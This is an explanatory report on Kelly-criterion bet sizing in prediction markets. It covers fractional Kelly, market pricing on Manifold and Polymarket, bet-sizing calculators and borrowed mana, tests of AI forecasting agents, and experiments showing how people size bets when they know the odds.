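Disliking losses is a legitimate reason to bet less, separate from uncertainty about the probability. SimonM noted that with a 60% chance of winning at even odds, three losses in a row cut a full Kelly bettor's bankroll roughly in half, and such a run happens about once every 24 bets. Over a long series of small bets, a full Kelly bettor has about a 50% chance of falling to half the starting bankroll at some point. At half Kelly, the chance is about one in eight.

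*Why fractional Kelly?* treats this caution as a wish to do well in unlucky runs. For 100 even-odds bets with a 70% chance of winning each, staking 28% maximises the final bankroll in a tenth-percentile run, compared with 40% in a typical run. About one run in ten has 64 wins or fewer, and 28% is the Kelly stake for a 64% chance of winning. SimonM thought none of the formal arguments for a particular level of caution would persuade anyone, because risk tolerance is personal.

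Demski admitted that Kelly betting with his savings still felt too risky. As a weaker proposal, he suggested setting aside a betting fund of, say, $100, betting the Kelly amount from it and never topping it up, so that its size would become a mark of honour or shame. A commenter objected that this led back to small bets, and that a serious fund would need five or six figures. The fund also fits badly with Demski's own test. Someone with $10,000 who bets the Kelly amount from a $100 fund is betting 1% of Kelly, which amounts to giving their own opinion a weight of 1%, and few people who argue about anything give their opinion so little weight. But the fund's size does provide a record of how good its owner's probabilities are.

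### Betting as a score

A trader who gives an event probability p and stakes full Kelly at the market price m multiplies their bankroll by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so each bet changes the logarithm of the trader's wealth by the trader's log score minus the market's. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the same relation between a gambler and a bookmaker.

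This explains the losses in the opening example. If the true chance is 60%, the bettor's belief of 70% and the market price of 50% are both ten percentage points off, but the belief has the worse expected log score, so the bettor's wealth shrinks.

Beygelzimer and colleagues model a whole market of traders who each stake full Kelly and ignore their own effect on the price. Bets for and against balance only when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose one trader has $900 and thinks an event has a 30% chance, and another has $100 and thinks it has an 80% chance. The price is 35%. If the event happens, the second trader's wealth rises to about $229 and the first's falls to $771. If they then bet on a similar event with the same beliefs, the price is 41%.

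This is also how a Bayesian would learn. Someone who gave the second trader a 10% chance of being right would raise it to 22.9% after seeing the event happen. The market's total log score can never fall far behind its best trader's, because no trader can end up with more than all of the money. If the best trader starts with a tenth of the money, the market's total is at most 2.3 points worse, however many events they bet on. When every trader bets a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth moves more slowly towards the accurate traders, and in the paper's simulations the price kept fluctuating long after the frequency of the event had settled.

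*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the model to compare forecasting programs. The programs bet against each other, and the method values their open bets at the current consensus price, so their ratings can change before the event is decided.

The 2012 paper also suggests how a trader could learn the right fraction of Kelly. The trader begins by giving equal weight to their own probability and the market's, and after each outcome raises the weight of whichever did better. This amounts to putting half of the bankroll into full Kelly bets and leaving the other half in cash, which is safe even if the trader's probabilities turn out to be worthless. In the example of a 50% belief and a 20% price, the fraction of Kelly rises from 50% to 71% if the event happens and falls to 38% if it doesn't.

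### When a more accurate forecaster loses

The link between accuracy and profit depends on the measure of accuracy. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a forecaster who is more accurate than the market loses money by following Kelly.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |
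| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Kelly bettor's bankroll is multiplied by | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The Brier score measures accuracy using the squared differences between the forecast and what happens. By this measure the forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market, mainly because the market is even further off about outcome A. But the Kelly bettor loses 28% of the bankroll on average.

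Gu and colleagues blame the loss on Kelly's assumption that the forecast is true. A more specific explanation is that the forecaster's log score is much worse than the market's. The forecaster gave 4% to the outcome that happens 80% of the time, while the market gave it 10%. A forecaster with a better log score than the market can't lose in this way, because full Kelly then gives a positive growth rate, which implies a positive average profit, as long as there are no fees and the bet doesn't move the price.

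With only two outcomes, a Kelly bettor whose forecast is more accurate than the price, by either measure, makes money on average. The bettor can only bet for the event or against it, and the true chance must lie on the forecast's side of the price, because otherwise the price would be closer to it. The bettor therefore takes the right side.

The bankroll can still shrink. Suppose the true chance is 10%, the price is 20% and the forecast is 1%. The forecast is closer to the truth than the price is, and a Kelly bettor stakes 95% of the bankroll on the event not happening. The average profit is about 12% of the bankroll per bet, but over a long series the bankroll shrinks by about 10% per bet, because the bettor loses 95% of it one time in ten.

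Gu and colleagues also tested betting strategies on 94,453 forecasts of events on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange. The forecasts came from 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The simulation used recorded prices and assumed that bets didn't move them. Full Kelly lost essentially the whole bankroll for 17 of the 18 forecasters, including four of the five with better Brier scores than the market. The other forecaster, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained about 1,247%, but the confidence interval ran from a near-total loss to more than a millionfold gain.

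These results may be unreliable because the Kelly formula printed in the paper is wrong for bets against the event. It divides the gap between the forecast and the price m by 1 − m for every bet, but bets against the event should use m as the divisor. At a price of 90% and a forecast of 60%, the correct stake is a third of the bankroll, while the printed formula gives three times the bankroll. The paper allows borrowing when the stake exceeds the bankroll, which the correct formula never requires. If the simulation followed the printed formula, it would have ruined many forecasters who could have survived with the correct stakes.

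The paper explains that Kelly is very sensitive to forecast errors and that one large loss can wipe out a compounding bankroll. This is still correct in principle. A related strategy divided a fixed budget among the bets in proportion to the same ratio, without compounding the winnings, and earned between 11% and 18% for the five forecasters that had beaten the market. Dividing the budget in proportion to the plain gap between forecast and price earned them between 26% and 39%.

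## How Manifold and Polymarket traders size bets

The Kelly formula assumes that a bettor can stake any amount at the quoted price. On Manifold, where people trade with a play currency called mana, a bet usually moves the price against the bettor, so they have to work out the stake and the price together.

### Bets that move the price

Manifold's automated market maker uses a formula to set prices and update them with each trade. It holds a pool of YES and NO shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. If the pool contains 100 of each, the product is 10,000, and the price of YES is the NO shares' fraction of the pool, or 50%. When a trader bets 200 mana on YES, the market maker adds 200 new shares of each kind to the pool. With 300 NO shares, the pool can keep only 33.3 YES shares, so the trader gets the other 266.7. *Designing Prediction Markets* derives the constant product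 from the requirement that the price of the next share always equals the market's probability.

For a trader with 1,000 mana who puts the chance at 60%, the simple formula gives a stake of 200 mana. But that stake would buy shares at an average price of 75%, move the market to 90%, and lose an average of 40 mana if the trader's estimate is right. A stake of 50 mana would break even on average. The true Kelly stake is about 20 mana, which would buy shares at an average price of 54.5%, move the market to 59%, and earn an average of about 2 mana.

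To find this stake, the trader compares what one more mana would gain and lose. If the next share costs m′, an extra mana adds (1 − m′)/m′ to wealth after a win and takes 1 from wealth after a loss. A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth divides each of these by the wealth it would change, and stops when

m′/(1 − m′) = p/(1 − p) × (wealth after a loss)/(wealth after a win).

In a small pool the last ratio is close to one, so the trader should bet until the price nearly reaches their own probability, and the size of the bankroll hardly matters. With a bankroll of 10,000 mana, the simple formula gives a stake of 2,000, but the true stake rises only from 20 to 22. With 50 mana, the formula gives 10 and the true stake is about 7, so the error is much smaller when the bankroll is small relative to the pool.

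The plain product is a special case of Manifold's formula. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older document, yes-or-no markets hold constant a weighted geometric mean of the two numbers of shares:

YES^w × NO^(1 − w)

where w is the probability at which the creator opened the market. With w at 50%, this is the square root of the product, so the example above is right for a market opened at 50%. In a market opened at 20% with 100 shares of each kind, a bet of 20 mana on YES takes the price from 20% to 38%. The weight can also change later. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user's proposal, explains that Manifold adjusts it when someone adds mana to the pool.

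The simple formula can apply again when other people have placed limit orders, which are offers to bet at a stated price. According to Manifold's FAQ, a trade fills these orders before it goes to the pool. If somebody has offered to bet several hundred mana on NO at 50%, the trader in the example can stake the full 200 without moving the price.

### Manifolio and other calculators

Will Howard released Manifolio, a free calculator for this arithmetic, on 10 August 2023. The user enters a Manifold username, a market and an estimate of the true probability, and Manifolio calculates the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, allowing for how the bet itself moves the price.

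Manifolio also accounts for the user's other bets. It simulates up to 50,000 ways the open positions might turn out, then looks for the best size for the new bet across all of them. Suppose a trader has 500 mana in cash and 500 in a single position priced at 50%, which will pay either 1,000 or nothing. For a new bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake would be 200 mana if the whole 1,000 counted as the bankroll, and 100 if only the cash did. The best stake is about 119, because the position might pay nothing and leave the trader with only the cash. If the other 500 were spread over many small positions, the best stake would be close to 200.

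Howard acknowledged the assumptions behind Manifolio's calculation. It treats the market price as correct for every other position the trader holds, so the bets it recommends are too small for a trader who has an edge in those markets. It also treats the outcomes as independent, so the bets are too large for someone with several bets on the same election. Finally, it assumes that the trader holds every position until the market resolves, although a trader who runs short of mana could sell.

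Before building it, Howard had described how he sized his bets by hand:

1. Estimate the true probability.
2. Work out the ordinary Kelly stake and cut it by about half.
3. Skip the bet if its expected rate of return is much worse than that of markets he has already bet on.
4. If the stake is far more than the market can absorb, bet until the price roughly reaches his estimate.
5. Otherwise adjust the formula for liquidity, and then move the stake up or down slightly "based on vibes".

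This works well in the example pool. Half of the formula's 200 is 100, which is far too much for the market, so Howard would bet until the price reached 60%. That takes 22.5 mana, compared with an exact Kelly stake of 20.2. The routine treats each market separately. To support this, he cited Whitrow (2007), which found that when there are only a few simultaneous bets, the best stakes are almost exactly proportional to the separate Kelly stakes.

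By 30 August 2023, the website had recorded 465 sessions, 403 of them from outside Britain, where Howard lived. Sixteen people other than Howard had used it to place bets, totalling 3,450 mana. The browser extension had 63 installs and 20 to 30 daily users. Howard knew of about five people who used the calculator a lot. He was surprised that so few people placed bets through it, and thought others might be copying the amount into Manifold by hand. Placing a bet through Manifolio required giving it an API key, which a commenter warned could be misused to trade on the user's account.

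It may no longer work, as a later commenter reported that the web version wouldn't accept links to user profiles. Terminator2, an AI agent that trades on Manifold, has a calculator with different inputs, including the number of days until the market resolves and a cash reserve. It stakes a quarter of Kelly on markets that resolve soon and less on those that resolve later, because they tie up mana for longer.

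### Betting with borrowed mana

Manifold's loans complicate bet sizing. Traders can borrow against their open positions. According to the FAQ, free users can borrow up to the value of those positions minus existing loans, and users on the highest subscription tier can borrow three times that amount. Manifold deducts repayment from the proceeds when a market resolves, and a heavily indebted trader's balance can fall below zero.

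A bettor with logarithmic utility can't accept any chance of ending with nothing, so strictly speaking, someone whose loans exceed their cash shouldn't bet at all, because all their open positions could lose. Manifolio relaxed this rule: it warned the user but still recommended a bet, as long as none of its simulated scenarios ended in ruin.

In January 2026, in the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a user called AnonUser reported usually owing about 125% of their net worth and spending their cash down to zero by the end of almost every day. When free loans stopped for a while, AnonUser raised the smallest edge worth betting on from 1.8% to 4%. By then the account had a net worth of 121,000 mana, loans of 126,000 and 200 in cash. AnonUser reported earning about 4,000 mana a month, so the approach was working, and total loss is unlikely when the money is spread over many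 unrelated markets. But this approach is a rule for choosing bets when cash is short, which the Kelly formula has no term for.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* shows that a loan adds little value to a short bet. In its example, a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of waiting makes a fair 100-mana bet that resolves in a week. The wait makes the bet worth −6.8 mana. A daily loan of 1% of the remaining stake raises that only to −6.6, while interest of 1% a day would raise it almost to zero.

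### Depth, fees and locked money on Polymarket

Polymarket traders use dollar-linked cryptocurrency and trade through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices, rather than against a pool. The price rises in steps as a buyer accepts successive offers, and the stopping rule above still applies.

Suppose 300 shares are on offer at 50 cents and many more at 54 cents, and a trader with $1,000 puts the chance at 60%. Buying all 300 costs $150 and leaves the trader with $850 after a loss or $1,150 after a win. At that point another share is worth buying only below about 52.6 cents, and the remaining shares cost 54 cents, so the trader should stop at $150. The simple formula gives the wrong amount at either price, $200 at 50 cents and $130 at 54 cents.

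In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2027) measured slippage while copying the trades of profitable Polymarket accounts. They made 20 live purchases of about $1 each and paid more than the original trader in 13 of them. The average difference was 0.6 cents a share. Price movements between the original trade and the copy may account for part of it, and purchases this small can't show what a large order would cost.

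The fees on these ten purchases ranged from nothing to 3.65 cents. Eight of the fees fit the formula of 5% of the stake multiplied by one minus the price. Under that formula, a $1 purchase at 50 cents has a fee of 2.5 cents, which raises the cost of each share to 51.25 cents. The Kelly stake then falls from 20% of the bankroll to 18% for a trader who estimates the chance at 60%, but from 4% to 1.5% for one who estimates it at 52%. At an estimate of 51%, the bet is no longer worth making.

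The time until a contract ends also matters, because the exchange keeps the buyer's money until then, as Meister (2024) points out in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*. The Kelly stake maximises growth per bet, however long the bet takes. A share bought at 50 cents with a 60% chance of paying has an expected return of 20%, or 60% a month if the event is ten days away and 2% a month if it is 300 days away. A trader with plenty of other opportunities should take the ten-day bet and may have to skip the 300-day one. According to *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, Polymarket pays interest, which makes up for some of the return lost while the money is tied up.

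Polymarket also lists many contracts that depend on the same events, such as whether oil will reach $100, $105 or $110 by the end of a month. Consider two contracts priced at 50%, each with a 60% chance of paying. The Kelly stake on each is about 19% of the bankroll if they are independent, but 10% if they always resolve the same way. A trader who wrongly treats them as independent stakes 38% on what is effectively a single bet, which reduces the growth rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

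Finding the right stakes for many contracts takes a computer, because each extra contract doubles the number of possible combinations of outcomes. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) reports that direct calculation works for up to about 24 bets, and presents a method that handles hundreds if the bets are independent.

### What successful traders are known to do

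Research for this report turned up no statement by a named Polymarket trader about using the Kelly rule, though some may well exist. *prediction market betting strategy* (2026) quotes Domer, who has made about 10,000 predictions on Polymarket, some 8,000 of them small, and earned more than $2.5 million in profit. Domer aims to be right 60% of the time and to judge results over the long term, but this doesn't show how he sizes his bets. A 60% success rate alone doesn't establish an edge either, because a trader with that rate who pays an average of 60 cents a share only breaks even.

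Trades on Polymarket are public, so researchers can see what successful accounts do. Of the 1.54 million accounts that Jia and Sun ranked by profit, about 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of all gains. Then, for a week in October 2026, they followed 985 accounts that looked skilled. Additions to existing positions made up 55.3% of the recorded actions, new positions 11.5%, reductions 3.9% and complete exits 0.4%. The rest were transfers and redemptions of resolved shares, so additions made up about 78% of trading actions.

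Jia and Sun suggest that these traders may prefer to build positions gradually. This does not show that they use Kelly betting, because the Kelly stake depends on the trader's bankroll and probability estimate, and the record contains neither. A trader who splits a large order to avoid moving the price will also add to the position repeatedly, however they chose the total.

In the October record, additions outnumbered reductions by 14 to 1. If anything, Kelly betting should produce more selling than that. Suppose a trader with $1,000 holds to a belief of 60% and buys 400 shares at 50 cents. If the price falls to 45 cents, the trader should buy another 194 shares. If it rises to 55 cents, the trader should sell 194, because the smaller edge justifies a smaller position. Traders have good reasons not to readjust constantly. For example, they may have to pay fees, and news that moves the price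 often changes their beliefs too. The ratio therefore doesn't rule out Kelly betting, but it provides little evidence for it.

### The Raven-Agent replay

Raven-Agent, the trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (July 2026), uses the Kelly criterion, which the paper compares with simpler ways of choosing a stake. Raven-Agent had already traded on Polymarket and recorded its forecasts and the prices at the time. The researchers replayed these decisions under five staking policies, keeping the forecasts fixed.

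| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stake proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the gap exceeds five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass all of the agent's filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on the same filtered trades | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

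The filters removed trades with stale data, low confidence, poor liquidity or too much money already on the same event. On the 42 trades that remained, varying the stakes was enough to turn a small loss into a profit. On the 58 unfiltered trades, betting more where the forecast differed most from the price lost heavily, because the largest differences were often due to forecasting errors.

The two sizing rules differ, though, because Kelly divides the gap by one minus the price and so stakes more on higher-priced contracts when the gap is the same. For a gap of ten points, quarter Kelly stakes 12.5% of the bankroll at a price of 80% and 3.1% at a price of 20%, while the other rule stakes the same share at both. The researchers didn't test quarter Kelly on all 58 trades or the other rule on the filtered 42, so their results don't show how much of the difference between −55.5% and +15.9% came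 from the filters and how much from the sizing.

Forty-two trades is also a very small sample. The paper gives overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 3.8% to 30.0% for the quarter Kelly return and −20.6% to 11.5% for flat stakes. The researchers calculated both intervals by resampling the trades at random as if they were unrelated, which understates the uncertainty if several depended on the same news. They valued unresolved positions at a later market price.

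The forecasts' accuracy is another reason for doubt. Their average squared error was 0.329 over the whole archive and 0.258 on the filtered trades, both worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by saying 50% every time. Good sizing can't create an edge from forecasts with no information in them, so either the larger stakes happened to fall on the better forecasts or the agent was lucky. An earlier set of 90 trades made 10.9% with flat stakes, but the researchers left out its Kelly stakes because the bankroll had been about a hundred times larger, so there is no second test of the Kelly result.

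### People who know the odds

Traders have to guess their edge. Players in two experiments were told their exact chance of winning, and most still chose poor stakes.

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. They could keep their winnings up to $250, but they learned of this limit only when a bet could reach it. Betting any fixed share between 10% and 20% of the balance on heads each time would have given about a 95% chance of reaching the limit.

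Only 21% of the players reached the maximum payout, and 28% went bust. The average bet was 15% of the balance, which would have worked very well if players had kept to it, but they bet too little and then too much. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, some of them on tails. Others doubled their bets after losses. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it didn't obviously help them. One barely doubled his money, and another broke even after about 100 flips.

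That experiment used the same coin throughout, so it couldn't show whether people bet more when their edge is larger. Atanasov, Dana and colleagues (2019), in *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing*, varied the chance of heads from flip to flip and displayed it each time. At even odds, the Kelly stake rises by one percentage point for each point of edge, but the 103 players' stakes rose by only 0.24 points. They bet as though they were fairly relaxed about risk when the edge was small and very averse to it when the edge was large, so no single level of risk aversion explains their bets.

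Players also staked a smaller share of their money as their balance grew. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people think in amounts, such as a $10 bet, when they should think in percentages.

A second group of 109 players saw the Kelly stake on the screen, in dollars and cents, before each flip. Their stakes rose by 0.68 points for each point of edge, which closed a little over half of the gap. They still adjusted the Kelly stake towards their own idea of a normal bet. The same problem arises when users of a calculator such as Manifolio read the recommended amount and then enter a different one.
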